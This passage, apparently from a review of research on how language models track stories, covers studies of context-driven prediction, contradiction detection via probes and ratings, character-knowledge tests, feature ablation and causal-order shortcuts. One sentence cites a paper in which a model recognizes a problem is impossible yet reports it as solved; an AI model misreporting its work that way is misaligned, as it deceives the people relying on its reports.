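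Without the story, all six models favoured the ordinary descriptions. With it, all six showed the reduction effect, but only the medium and large Dutch versions of GPT-2 showed a reversal. In the other four, the story removed the default preference without reliably reversing it, since the remaining difference between the two kinds of description was too small to distinguish from chance. Michaelov and colleagues warn against attributing the reversals to GPT-2's design, because the models also differed in size, training data and vocabulary, and a third model showed a reversal until they corrected for the number of tests.

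English models did better. In *When Language Models Fall in Love*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023) translated and edited the stories and tested ten models, from the smallest GPT-2 to a 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA. After a story about a diamond that eats erasers and likes to sing, "foolish" was on average less surprising to the models than "valuable". Without the story, "valuable" was less surprising. All ten models showed this reversal on average, and the large ones did so in more than 90% of the stories. Next-word prediction can therefore produce a reversal, and the four Dutch models that fell short were probably just weaker.

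### Related words or the event itself

The reversal may show that a model has recorded the peanut as a creature with feelings, but it could also come from the story's wording. The story is full of words like "singing", "crazy" and "cute", which often occur near "in love" and may make that phrase more probable by association, regardless of who is singing about whom. Michaelov and colleagues call this possibility lexical priming. They contrast it with event-level priming, in which the described event, here a courtship, makes words connected with it more likely.

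To see how much lexical priming could account for on its own, the researchers replaced the language models with word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers, about 300 in this case, calculated from the words that appear near a given word in a large collection of text, so words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The researchers averaged the vectors of all the words before the critical one and measured how far "salted" and "in love" were from that average. Averaging discards word order, so the result contains no information about who did what.

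Michaelov and colleagues tried three sets of Dutch word vectors. The story reduced the advantage of the ordinary description with all three, and reversed it with two. Word vectors can't represent events, yet they did as well on this test as the best of the six language models. The finding also weakens the original argument about people, because related words are known to reduce the N400. Michaelov and colleagues conclude only that the peanut stories can't rule out word association, not that people or language models rely on it.

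A changed story could distinguish between the explanations. Suppose a woman dances and sings about a man she has just met, is totally crazy about him, and absent-mindedly opens a bag with one peanut left in it. Most of the words that suggest love are still there, so an average of word vectors would still be closer to "in love" than to "salted", but a reader who has kept track of the characters would expect the peanut to be salted.

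Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, used a different control. They kept the target sentence the same and changed only the context before it, to isolate the context's effect. For example, "The girl had a little beak" follows either a sentence saying that the girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween or one saying that she was a very cute child. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 billion parameters. The key word, such as "beak", was more probable after the context that explained it in 90% to 99% of cases, and instruction tuning made little difference.

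The contrast was weaker for the probability of the whole sentence, which was higher after the costume in only 76% to 84% of cases. The sentence goes on to mention a bright yellow tail, which a model can predict from "beak" even if nothing has explained why a girl has either. Scoring whole sentences can therefore make contradictions harder to detect, because the surprise falls mostly on one word and the words after it can partly offset it. The experiment also does not rule out lexical priming, since "canary" might make "beak" more likely even if the girl had only bought a canary.

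Hanna and colleagues tried to remove most of the helpful words. They generated 10,000 fragments such as "The chair spoke and began to", in which a single verb shows that the object is alive. They then compared each model's probabilities for the next word with its probabilities after "The chair began to" and after the same words with a human subject, such as "The woman began to". The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

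$$D_{KL}(A\parallel O)=\sum_w A(w)\log\frac{A(w)}{O(w)}$$

In this formula, A(w) is the probability of the next word w after the human subject, and O(w) is its probability after the talking chair.

In every model, a single verb such as "sighed" moved the predictions for an object towards those for a human. In Meta's OPT models, the predictions were then closer to those for a human than to those for an ordinary chair, but this was only weakly true in the LLaMA models. Results also varied widely between sentences. After a kilt "commented and started to", the most likely next words included "walk" and "laugh", but after a telephone "sighed and began to", the most likely next word was "ring".

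The telephone example shows Sally's problem on a small scale, since the prediction follows what usually accompanies the noun rather than what the sentence has just established. The kilt example is harder to interpret. People usually do the commenting, so a model that relied on the verb and ignored the kilt would also predict "laugh". Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that experiments on a model's outputs cannot establish how it produces them. These experiments show that a few words of fiction can outweigh a strong default, at least in models from 2023 and earlier, but not whether the models assigned the new property to the right character.

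### A surprising person with a shovel

The peanut story makes one outcome likely. A story can also signal that something odd is coming without indicating what. Rohde, Futrell and Lucas (2021), in *What's new?*, studied how people read such passages. The narrator introduces a cousin, Mary, either as a boring person who always does the expected thing or as a surprising person who never does. Mary then uses a shovel either to dig a hole or to chop carrots.

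They start from the idea that people seldom say what everyone already assumes. A room full of air is far more common than a room full of zombies, but a writer would normally mention only the zombies. Readers who take this into account should sometimes find an improbable event easier to read about than a probable one, even though they could not have guessed the improbable one.

Participants pressed a key to reveal each word, and the researchers analysed reading times from 110 participants. Each participant read only four of the test passages, so that they wouldn't get used to strange tools. Reading times showed no clear difference at the word for the tool, but an effect appeared at the last word of the sentence. For the surprising cousin, people spent an average of 548 milliseconds on that last word if she had chopped carrots with a shovel and 748 if she had dug a hole with one. For the boring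 cousin, the times were 718 and 657, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A reasonable explanation for the delay is that readers can't tell that a sentence contains nothing surprising until it ends. When the surprising cousin picks up a shovel to dig a hole, something odd may still follow. In a separate task, Rohde and colleagues asked people to continue sentences after the ordinary tool, and one person had her brushing her teeth with a toothbrush "dipped in applesauce".

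Liu, Oh and Demberg (2026), in *Unpredictable But Expected*, tested language models on a version of these passages in which the action stays the same and the tool changes (Mary digs a hole with a fork or with a shovel). They define three effects in terms of E, the expectedness of a tool in a given context. In their first experiment, higher expectedness means lower surprisal. The last column gives the range across nine models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The figures are standardized differences, and a positive number means the effect is present.

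| Effect | Definition | Result for the surprising cousin |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitation | E(fork, surprising) − E(fork, boring) > 0 | 1.24 to 3.79 |
| Inhibition | E(shovel, boring) − E(shovel, surprising) > 0 | 1.78 to 4.01 |
| Reversal | E(fork, surprising) − E(shovel, surprising) > 0 | −4.44 to −1.28 |

In every model, the description of Mary made the fork more probable and the shovel less probable, as it should, but the shovel remained much more probable than the fork. Liu and colleagues also tested scenes from a dream, sentences of the form "What she was digging the hole with was a ...", and exchanges of text messages. Across all four kinds of context, the estimated reversal effect was −4.593, with an interval from −5.412 to −3.799, so the ordinary word clearly stayed more probable. The stories about Mary cover only 13 pairs of actions and tools, but the researchers again found strongly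 negative reversal effects at the critical word when they built 117 new pairs of tasks and tools and 72 pairs of tasks and places and tested Qwen3-32B on them.

### One likely word against many unlikely ones

Language models reversed their usual prediction in the peanut story but not in the fork story. Both results can be right, because the two stories call for different kinds of prediction. Rohde and colleagues had already drawn this distinction in their study of human readers, and Liu and colleagues make a similar point about models. A peanut that sings about a girl is probably in love, so the probability taken from "salted" can go to a handful of words. If Mary never does the expected thing, she might be digging with a fork, a violin or many other things, so the probability taken from "shovel" has to be spread over all of them.

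Suppose that a model gives these probabilities for the tool Mary uses to dig. The numbers are invented.

| Tool | Boring Mary | Surprising Mary |
|---|---|---|
| shovel | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| other ordinary tools, together | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| each of forty odd tools, including the fork | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| all forty odd tools, together | 0.04 | 0.60 |

The change in Mary's character makes the fork 15 times more likely and the shovel 3.5 times less likely, which shows both facilitation and inhibition. But the shovel is still about 13 times as likely as the fork (their surprisals are 2.3 and 6.1 bits), so there is no reversal. The probability of odd tools as a group rises from 4% to 60%, so the model now predicts that Mary will probably use an odd tool, but not which one.

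As with the vegetarian's order, what a reader sees depends on how the software picks each word. If it always picks the most likely word, surprising Mary digs with a shovel every time, just as boring Mary does. If it samples, she uses an odd tool in 60% of the stories and a shovel in 20%. To avoid gibberish, some writing software also discards any word less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one before it samples. Here the cut-off would be 2%, which would remove all forty odd tools.

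Real models partly show the same shift towards odd tools. Liu and colleagues drew 100 continuations per passage from each of five models and calculated the entropy of the answers, which is higher when the answers are more varied. On average, entropy rose from 1.77 for the boring cousin to 2.04 for the surprising one. It rose much more in people's answers, from 1.62 to 2.56, in the experiment by Rohde and colleagues. The models' answers for the surprising cousin also tended to be less typical of the task.

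For example, the small model Llama 3.1 8B mostly predicted garden tools for boring Mary, along with a few oddities such as a hammer. For surprising Mary, the list grew to include a bowling ball, a toothpick, a needle and a dog. But the three most likely answers were "shovel", "spade" and "spoon" in both cases, and the model still gave ordinary tools more weight than a reader would probably want.

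So a missing reversal is not enough to show that a model took a shortcut. No reader could have predicted the fork, and a model that ranked it first would be guessing. The shovel's probability is a fairer test. The passage introduces the sentence as an example of Mary never doing things as expected, so ending it at "shovel" would contradict the introduction. A careful predictor should still give the shovel some probability, because the surprise may come later, as it does with the applesauce. But it should give the shovel much less than it would without that introduction. If the shovel's probability fell below that of a typical odd tool, a reversal would appear even though nobody could guess which odd tool was coming. The negative scores could therefore arise because probability is spread across many odd tools, because the models give too much weight to the ordinary tool, or both.

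### Asking a model how well the fork fits

In their last experiment, Liu and colleagues asked for judgments instead of measuring word probabilities. Three reasoning models (OpenAI's GPT-5 and two versions of Qwen3), which work through a problem in text before they answer, rated how well the tool suited the passage from 0 to 100. The models showed all three effects, including the reversal, for the surprising cousin and the dream scenes, where the text openly signals that something unusual may happen. The researchers conclude that sensitivity to newsworthy content probably comes from inference after the fact, since the next-word probabilities could not account for it.

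The ratings don't support quite so sharp a contrast, because E means something different in this experiment. It is the change in a tool's ratings from a neutral passage to one with the cue, positive if they rose and negative if they fell. Suppose the cue raises the fork from 5 to 45 and lowers the shovel from 95 to 60. The fork then scores +40 and the shovel −35, and the fork's 75-point lead counts as a reversal although the model still rates the shovel higher. In the terms Michaelov and colleagues used for the peanut, a positive difference between the scores guarantees only a reduction. The word probabilities might also have passed this kind of test, since facilitation and inhibition were both present for the surprising cousin.

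Ratings also let a model score the fork highly even when many other tools are suitable. Probabilities must add up to one, so forty equally suitable tools have to share that total, but a model can rate each of them 80. Part of the difference between the experiments may therefore come from asking for ratings instead of measuring probabilities. Finding out how much the reasoning contributed would require ratings from the same models without reasoning.

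The models' accounts of their reasoning help show where the ratings reflect a real reversal of judgment. Liu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, label 760 summaries of that reasoning, all for passages with an odd word in a context meant to invite one. For the surprising cousin, it labeled 94% of the summaries as recognizing that the description pointed to something unusual, and 92% as concluding that the odd tool fitted. One described the fork as a "plausible choice" given her surprising nature. A full reversal is therefore likely in that case, though the score alone doesn't establish it.

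For the dream scenes, 80% recognized the cue, but only 43% accepted the odd word, even though the reversal score was positive. In one passage, Mary dreams that she puts her groceries in the wardrobe. That can happen in a dream, but she could also dream of putting them in the refrigerator, so the cue is weaker than a statement that someone never does the expected thing.

Grammar was the hardest cue for the models to use. From "What she was digging the hole with was a ...", a human reader can infer that the next word will be the important new information, and people responded to this construction in the study by Rohde and colleagues. The models treated it as a sign of something surprising in only 1% of their summaries, and in 88% they concluded that the odd tool did not fit. Some summaries described the phrasing as unnatural. The models could use a cue to expect something unusual when the story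 stated it explicitly, but they mostly missed it when it was conveyed by sentence structure.

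## Contradictions that models register but do not report

In the fork story, the models' word probabilities and ratings gave different impressions of how much the context had changed their expectations. The difference can be larger when a story contains a contradiction. A model may assign a lower probability to a sentence because it contradicts the story, yet rate the story as almost perfectly coherent when asked about it as a whole.

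### Timing readers at a contradiction

Experiments on this question use the contradiction paradigm, a method that Albrecht and O'Brien used in 1993. Researchers write two versions of a story that differ in one early detail. After a passage about something else, both versions reach the same target sentence, which fits one version and contradicts the other. If people read the sentence more slowly in the contradictory version, they must have recalled the early detail, because the sentence and the lines just before it are the same in both versions.

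Frick and Schüler (2026), in *Validation of illustrated texts*, describe a typical case. The main characters of a story see some men playing either chess or cards, depending on the version, and a later sentence mentions the men playing chess. Readers who were told about a card game slow down at that sentence and often at the next one too. In the theory they describe, this checking is passive. New words bring related information back from memory, the reader links the two, and a quick comparison reveals the mismatch.

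But readers who slow down at a contradiction do not always notice it. Frick and Schüler cite a 2023 study by Singer and colleagues, who asked people to judge whether each sentence was consistent with everything before it. People accepted nearly half of the contradictory sentences, although the same texts had slowed readers down in an earlier experiment. In Frick and Schüler's own three experiments, which added pictures to some of the stories, people still missed at least 40% of the contradictions.

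### Twenty-five pairs of stories

De Langis and colleagues applied the paradigm to language models. They took 18 pairs of stories from a reading study by Rizzella and O'Brien, *When Prospective Information Conflicts with Current Information* (2024), and wrote seven more with help from the model Claude and comments from psychologists. In the coherent version of Mary's story, she never worries about her diet, so the cheeseburger causes no conflict.

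They tested six open, post-trained models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Two are reasoning models: Qwen3 8B and a version of Llama 8B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, which is also a reasoning model.

The first measure was the perplexity of the target sentence, given everything before it. For every token, each layer of a model also produces a list of numbers, called activations. The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from these activations whether a story was the coherent or the incoherent version. They trained the probes on most of the pairs and tested them on the rest. They kept both versions of a story in the same group, so a probe could not score well by recognizing a story it had already seen. They placed one set of probes at the last token of the target sentence and another at the last token of the story.

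Finally, they asked the models to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7. Small changes in a prompt can alter a model's answer, so they combined three wordings of the question with ten layouts and averaged the ratings over the resulting 30 prompts.

The first four numeric columns show how accurately each measure separates coherent from incoherent stories, where guessing would score 0.50. The last two show the mean ratings.

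| Model | Probe at the contradiction | Probe at the end | Perplexity | Stated judgement | Mean rating, coherent | Mean rating, incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 6.26 | 6.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 6.47 | 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 6.63 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 6.21 | 5.53 |
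| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 6.17 | 5.97 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 6.17 | 5.00 |

In every model, the probe at the contradiction was more accurate than the model's stated judgement. Only Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 8B rated the incoherent stories more than a point lower on average than the coherent ones. Asking for a true-or-false judgement of coherence did not help. When the researchers asked about quality instead, every model's mean ratings for the two versions differed by less than half a point.

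Qwen2.5 7B has an accuracy of 0.72 in the judgement column, but its mean ratings for drafts with and without the contradiction are almost identical. The differences between ratings must therefore usually have been in the right direction but very small. A writer who asked this model about a single draft would see a rating of about 6.6 whether or not Mary had broken her diet.

De Langis and colleagues conclude that reasoning did not substantially improve the ratings. This holds for the Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, which did no better than ordinary Llama 8B. Qwen3 8B did separate the two versions much better than Qwen2.5 7B, but it is also a newer model, so the improvement may not come from reasoning. Its reasoning also produced false alarms, such as a comment that it was "a bit odd" for a man named Bill in one story to exercise before and after his walks.

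### Why the ratings may fall short of the activations

Rating a story is harder than the probe and perplexity tests because the model has to find the problem itself, among many sentences that contain none. The researchers trained the probes on labelled examples and applied them to a sentence they had already chosen, and they calculated perplexity for that same sentence.

The information may also fade. Probes were less accurate at the end of the story than at the contradiction, and Llama 3.1 70B, which tied for the best probe at the end, had the widest gap between its ratings. But Qwen2.5 72B had an equally good probe and a much narrower gap, and Qwen3 8B had a wide gap and a poor probe. De Langis and colleagues also acknowledge that a model can attend to the target sentence when it reaches the question, so the information need not be present at the last token.

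The rating question may be part of the problem. One strange dinner order in an otherwise coherent story might reasonably earn a 6, and the study has no human ratings of the same stories for comparison. One of the three wordings also asks the model to rate "the quality of the story" on a scale from poor to high coherence. A model that rated quality rather than coherence would have little reason to give Mary's story a lower score.

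The most serious doubt is whether the probes detected incoherence or only unexpectedness. De Langis and colleagues left this question to future work in the first version of their paper (December 2025). In the published version (March 2026), they added stories in which an explanation makes the odd event coherent but still unexpected. Probes separated these explained stories from the incoherent ones with 0.41 to 0.64 accuracy, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with so few stories. But they were no better at separating the explained stories from the ordinary coherent ones (0.43 to 0.54). If the probes responded only to unexpectedness, they should have separated those two groups.

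Models may still represent finer distinctions internally. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) reports that one open model represents falsehood and impossibility differently in its activations.

The gap between activations and ratings, if real, would not be unique to models. The readers Frick and Schüler describe also reacted to contradictions they failed to report, even though they had the easier task of judging one sentence at a time.

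### Broken settings and broken characters

De Langis and colleagues sorted the contradictions into two kinds. In 15 pairs, a character acts against an established trait, as when Kim, who pets every dog she sees, runs from one in fear. In the other 10, an event conflicts with the setting, as when the Smiths get caught in a rainstorm on holiday in the desert.

Contradictions about a story's setting seemed to affect the models more than contradictions about its characters. Perplexity rose more, and probes were generally more accurate. De Langis and colleagues suggest that a model can use general knowledge to recognize that rain in the desert is odd, but can learn that Kim loves dogs only from the story. If so, models may rely more on what is typical of the world than on a situation model, which would be a shortcut in the sense used here.

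The perplexity figures give this little support. The researchers compared the rise in points, but the target sentences in the setting stories were harder to predict even when they fitted. A fairer comparison uses the ratio. For a target sentence *t* of *T* tokens, after an inconsistent situation *sᵢ* or a consistent one *s꜀*,

$$\ln\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(t\mid s_i)}{\mathrm{PPL}(t\mid s_c)}=\frac{1}{T}\big[\ln P(t\mid s_c)-\ln P(t\mid s_i)\big]$$

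The right side is the extra surprisal per token that the contradiction causes, and the sentence's prior plausibility cancels. The next table applies this to the mean perplexities for the 18 original pairs.

| Model | Broken trait | Ratio | Broken setting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5 → 11.3 | 1.7 | 22.1 → 35.8 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 → 11.7 | 1.9 | 16.0 → 31.3 | 2.0 |
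| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.2 → 9.3 | 1.5 | 16.4 → 25.1 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.1 → 13.3 | 2.2 | 14.5 → 27.6 | 1.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 12.1 → 22.3 | 1.8 | 39.8 → 84.3 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.7 → 16.8 | 1.7 | 23.7 → 49.8 | 2.1 |

For Llama 3.1 70B, a broken setting adds about 15 points of perplexity and a broken trait only 5, but both roughly double it. Across the six models, perplexity rises by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 for traits and 1.5 to 2.1 for settings, and in two models the trait ratio is higher. Most of the asymmetry in perplexity therefore seems to come from the choice of sentences, although these ratios divide one average by another and are only a rough guide to individual stories.

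The difference between the probes remains, but it is based on ten pairs of one kind and fifteen of the other, and the two kinds involve different events. The setting contradictions may have been more blatant.

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks because it uses reading times averaged over the coherent and incoherent versions. In Rizzella and O'Brien's data, readers spent an average of 1,968 milliseconds on the target sentence in setting stories and 1,914 in trait stories, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The relevant quantity is how much a contradiction slowed readers in each type of story, which De Langis and colleagues did not test because they had too little data.

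The two kinds of contradiction also overlap, because detecting either one takes both a fact from the story and general knowledge. To detect the problem with Mary's cheeseburger, a model needs the story's fact that she is a vegetarian and the general knowledge that vegetarians don't eat beef. For the Smiths' rainstorm, it needs to combine their being in the desert with the knowledge that deserts are dry. De Langis and colleagues propose a better test, which uses a fantasy world with its own rules, where general knowledge would be useless or misleading.

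### Other stories and newer models

Other researchers have found that surprisal rises at contradictions. In *When Context Misleads*, Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on short Dutch stories. In one coherent version, Megan eats a yellow apple but not a green pear, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. In an incoherent version, she eats a yellow pear but not a green apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple.

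The surprisal of "apple" was higher in the incoherent version, even though both versions mention an apple once before the critical word and the incoherent one does so more recently. If the models had merely favoured words they had just seen, "apple" would have been at least as predictable in the incoherent version, so the models had used some information about what Megan ate.

But mentioning the word earlier also lowered its surprisal. The surprisal of "apple" was even higher when the first day's events included no apple at all, although Megan had not eaten one in either case. Takmaz and colleagues call this a coherence illusion, in which a matching word makes a contradictory sentence seem to fit. Human readers show it too, spending less time looking at the contradictory word when it matches something earlier. Surprisal at a contradiction therefore reflects both the plot and the overlap in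 wording.

Stated judgements vary a good deal between models. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) asked models whether short stories contained a continuity error. In half of the stories, a language model had rewritten the later part to contradict an earlier fact, and people had checked the result. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50, no better than guessing, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.57. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scored 0.76, the same as a group of English students. The results for the open models in the paired-story study may therefore understate what stronger models of the same period could report.

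Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?*, had newer models judge 1,000 stories, in half of which a character acts on something he or she could not know. Claude 4.5 Opus judged about 68% of the stories correctly, GPT-5.4 about 60% and Gemini 3 Pro about 57%. Two people who each judged 50 stories averaged 76%.

These totals don't show that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro erred in opposite directions. GPT-5.4 accepted 93% of the sound stories but caught only 27% of the flawed ones, while Gemini 3 Pro accepted only 28% of the sound stories but caught 86% of the flawed ones. A model's verdict therefore depends partly on how readily it calls any story flawed, which may also help explain the high ratings for Mary's story.

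Telling the models to consider what each character knew raised their accuracy by an average of 12.6 percentage points. In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues scored how precisely models could point out the error in the flawed stories, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-5.4 scored 0.12 unaided, 0.30 when the researchers highlighted both the faulty action and the fact that the character could not have known, and 0.61 when they also told it to focus on the character's knowledge. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models do not yet understand how people's actions depend on what they know. The figures could equally mean that the models can do much of this check but rarely do it unprompted.

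The same weakness affects how models continue a story. In one example, Mark throws a stick for his dog, Rufus, who finds a badly injured person out of Mark's sight. The models had to choose whether Mark would look for Rufus or call an ambulance. Calling an ambulance is the typical response, but Mark doesn't know anyone is hurt. On 500 such questions, Claude 4.5 Opus chose correctly 69% of the time and GPT-5.4 61%, compared with 92% for people. With the reminder about knowledge, the best model reached 85%.

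These experiments measured only answers, so they cannot show whether the models' activations contained the contradiction. None of them used the strongest models of late 2026. Outside fiction, *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes a similar gap, in which a model recognizes that a problem is impossible and still reports it as solved. That paper tested models as recent as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

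Small models can also track objects well, which is one part of building a situation model. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) found that models with fewer than a billion parameters could follow objects through a story better than people could. The stories came from templates, and objects changed only in location. A change of location is easier to define than a violation of somebody's character. Still, the result makes it less likely that the 8-billion-parameter models rated contradictory stories highly because they could not keep track of anything in them.

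### Switching off the parts that respond to stories

A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model never uses. Ablation, which switches off part of a model, is a more direct test of what the model uses. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (Liu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses ablation to test whether some parts of a model matter more for stories than for other text.

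They began with a score for how narrative a passage is. The score averages three ratings from 1 to 5, which measure how much the passage centres on a few characters, how clearly its events follow each other, and how vividly it creates a world. Language models rated 13,530 short passages from 18 genres, ranging from fairy tales to Supreme Court opinions. People rated another 394, which the researchers kept for checking the results.

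They then ran the passages through GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the activity of individual neurons, of attention heads (which carry information between positions in the text) and of features. Features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates a model's activations **x** as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$\mathbf{x}\approx\mathbf{b}+\sum_j z_j\mathbf{d}_j$$

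In this formula, **b** is a constant, **d***ⱼ* is the direction that represents feature *j*, and *zⱼ* is how active the feature is. To ablate the feature, the researchers subtracted *zⱼ***d***ⱼ* from the activations at each token. They selected every feature whose average activity had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with the narrative score. In Llama, this gave 1,211 features, about 0.1% of the total.

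Ablating the selected features raised prediction loss more for passages that people had rated as more narrative. The correlation between the increase in loss and the ratings was 0.83 to 0.86 across the three models, compared with almost zero for the same number of random features. The correlation was 0.65 to 0.84 for neurons and at most 0.27 for attention heads.

The ablation also changed what Gemma and Llama wrote. When the researchers removed only the features most closely tied to characters and asked Llama for a story about repairing a bicycle, it gave advice on repairing one instead.

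Liu and colleagues gave Gemma and Llama several standard tests to see whether the features help with understanding stories as well as writing them. XStoryCloze is a multilingual version of the Story Cloze Test. CosmosQA contains questions about causes and consequences in personal blog stories, and OpenBookQA, the non-narrative control, contains elementary science questions. The table gives the intact model's accuracy and the change in percentage points after ablation.

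| Test | Gemma, intact | Selected features | Random features | Llama, intact | Selected features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XStoryCloze, English | 82.7 | −11.6 | −2.6 | 85.0 | −7.1 | −0.7 |
| XStoryCloze, Russian | 74.7 | −10.2 | −2.6 | 76.2 | −1.6 | −0.9 |
| CosmosQA | 42.6 | −6.2 | −3.4 | 81.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 69.4 | −0.5 | −3.1 | 86.9 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

The English results are consistent with the idea that the features help a model choose a coherent ending, since the selected features mattered more than random ones for the stories but not for the science questions. But the harm carried over to Russian, Chinese and Hindi only in Gemma. In Llama, the loss in those languages was about the same as with random features, which is puzzling if the features represent characters and events in a form that doesn't depend on language. Three tests of whether models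 prefer false or unsupported statements showed no consistent pattern.

The contrast with the science questions is also less clear than it seems. On XStoryCloze, Liu and colleagues scored each model by the probability it gave to whole endings, so anything that damages the prediction of story prose can lower the score. On OpenBookQA, the model only had to predict the letter of the right answer. CosmosQA also uses letters, which makes it the fairer comparison, and there removing the selected features lowered the score by only 2.8 points more than removing random ones in Gemma and 1.6 in Llama. Even these differences could be partly due to the choice of random features, which matched the selected ones in number but not in how active they were. Removing more active features may do more damage whatever they represent.

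Many of the selected features seem to respond to the surface of the text. One Gemma feature that has a 0.86 correlation with the narrative score has the automatic description "punctuation and sentence endings", and Llama has a similar one at 0.81. Stories may use full stops and commas differently from legal opinions, so a feature could track how narrative a text is without representing any character or event. However, these descriptions can be inaccurate, and other features have descriptions that mention emotions, relationships and sequences of events.

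The ablation may therefore have damaged the models' ability to track style, plot, or both. Applying it to paired stories would help to separate these effects. If the features carry information about the plot, removing them should shrink the extra surprisal when the vegetarian orders a cheeseburger. If they mainly carry style, the probability of the order should fall by about the same ratio in both versions.

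## Remembered plots and the order of events

A continuation in which Mary the vegetarian orders a cheeseburger contradicts a single fact. A plot also depends on causal links between events, and a reader needs to know these links to judge what could happen next. A language model can get many of them right without using the story. One shortcut is to treat an event mentioned early as the cause of the events mentioned after it. Another is to recall a causal link, or a whole storyline, that was common in the training text.

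Both shortcuts usually give the right answer. According to *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025), causes tend to come before effects in text, and models can use this pattern to answer causal questions without working out the cause. The pattern fails in a flashback or in a detective story that opens with the body.

### Effects told before their causes

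Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, tested both shortcuts. They built their first set of narratives in four steps:

1. A language model proposes a list of ordinary events, such as an art exhibition, a wine tasting and a charity fundraiser.
2. The researchers link a few of these events into a chain in which each one causes the next.
3. The model writes one sentence for each link, making it clear that the second event would not have happened without the first.
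4. The sentences run either forwards from the first cause or backwards from the last effect. Told backwards, the example starts with a fundraiser that was possible because of a wine tasting, and only then explains that the tasting resulted from an art exhibition.

This produced about 2,500 narratives. Researchers who didn't know the intended chain worked it out from the text in 98% of a sample of 100 narratives, so the narratives were clear enough for people to follow.

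Three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, answered yes-or-no questions about whether one event had directly or indirectly caused another. GPT-4o did very well on the forward narratives and worse on the backward ones, where it often assumed the event mentioned first was the cause. Its accuracy tended to fall further as the chains got longer. Neither asking it to reason step by step nor showing it worked examples made much difference, even though one of the examples told its events backwards.

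Yamin and colleagues got better results by asking GPT-4o to arrange all the events in a single causal chain and then reading the answer to each question off that chain themselves. Accuracy on the backward narratives was then as high as on the forward ones. But when they gave the model both the chain and the narrative and asked the yes-or-no question again, the improvement disappeared, even though the prompt stated that each item in the chain caused every item after it.

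GPT-4o could extract the right order of events from a text and then give answers that contradicted that order. Yamin and colleagues suspect that building the chain makes the model consider the whole narrative, and that it returns to the shortcut when it sees the narrative again.

Narration order also affects newer models, at least when they judge timing rather than cause. In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna correctly judged which event came first in 28% of pairs narrated in reverse and in 44% of the others. A Gemini model scored 21% and 45%, a DeepSeek model 42% and 54%, and a Qwen model 18% and 26%. For every model except Qwen, about three quarters of the wrong answers on reversed pairs matched the order of narration.

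However, the prompts also listed the events, and the order of that list may explain part of the effect. Gemini's accuracy fell sharply whenever the list contradicted the true chronology, regardless of the order in the narrative, so it may have been following the list rather than the story.

Models use the form of the verb as a cue, as well as the order of events. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (2025) describes an experiment in which models explained a sudden loud noise at the end of a short story. They were more likely to attribute the noise to an earlier event when the verb presented that event as ongoing rather than finished, and people show the same tendency.

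### Causes that contradict common knowledge

Yamin and colleagues next wrote narratives whose causal links were unusual. In one, a woman's stressful job leads to a lack of sleep, which makes her unusually cheerful, and her cheerfulness improves her thinking. A model asked whether the job led to her happiness should answer "yes" based on the story, but would probably answer "no" if it relied on general knowledge. These narratives always put causes before effects, so the order of telling could not explain errors.

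For more realistic material, they used CauseNet, a database of causal claims taken from Wikipedia and other web pages. They chained claims together to make two kinds of narrative, semi-synthetic and real-world. A language model wrote the sentences for the semi-synthetic narratives. For the real-world ones, they used the original sentences from the web, choosing those that a model judged to follow on from each other.

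To find conflicts, the researchers asked each model, without showing it the narrative, whether the first event typically causes the second and whether it would be atypical for the first to cause the second. About 5% of the relations contradicted what the model had learned in training. The researchers then collected 100 narratives that contained such a relation and 100 that did not. The table gives accuracy in percent.

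| Model and narratives | Direct answer, no conflict | Direct answer, conflict | Step-by-step reasoning, conflict | Answer from the chain, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, semi-synthetic | 99.8 | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| GPT-4o, real-world | 90.9 | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, semi-synthetic | 88.4 | 61.4 | 57.9 | 98.2 |
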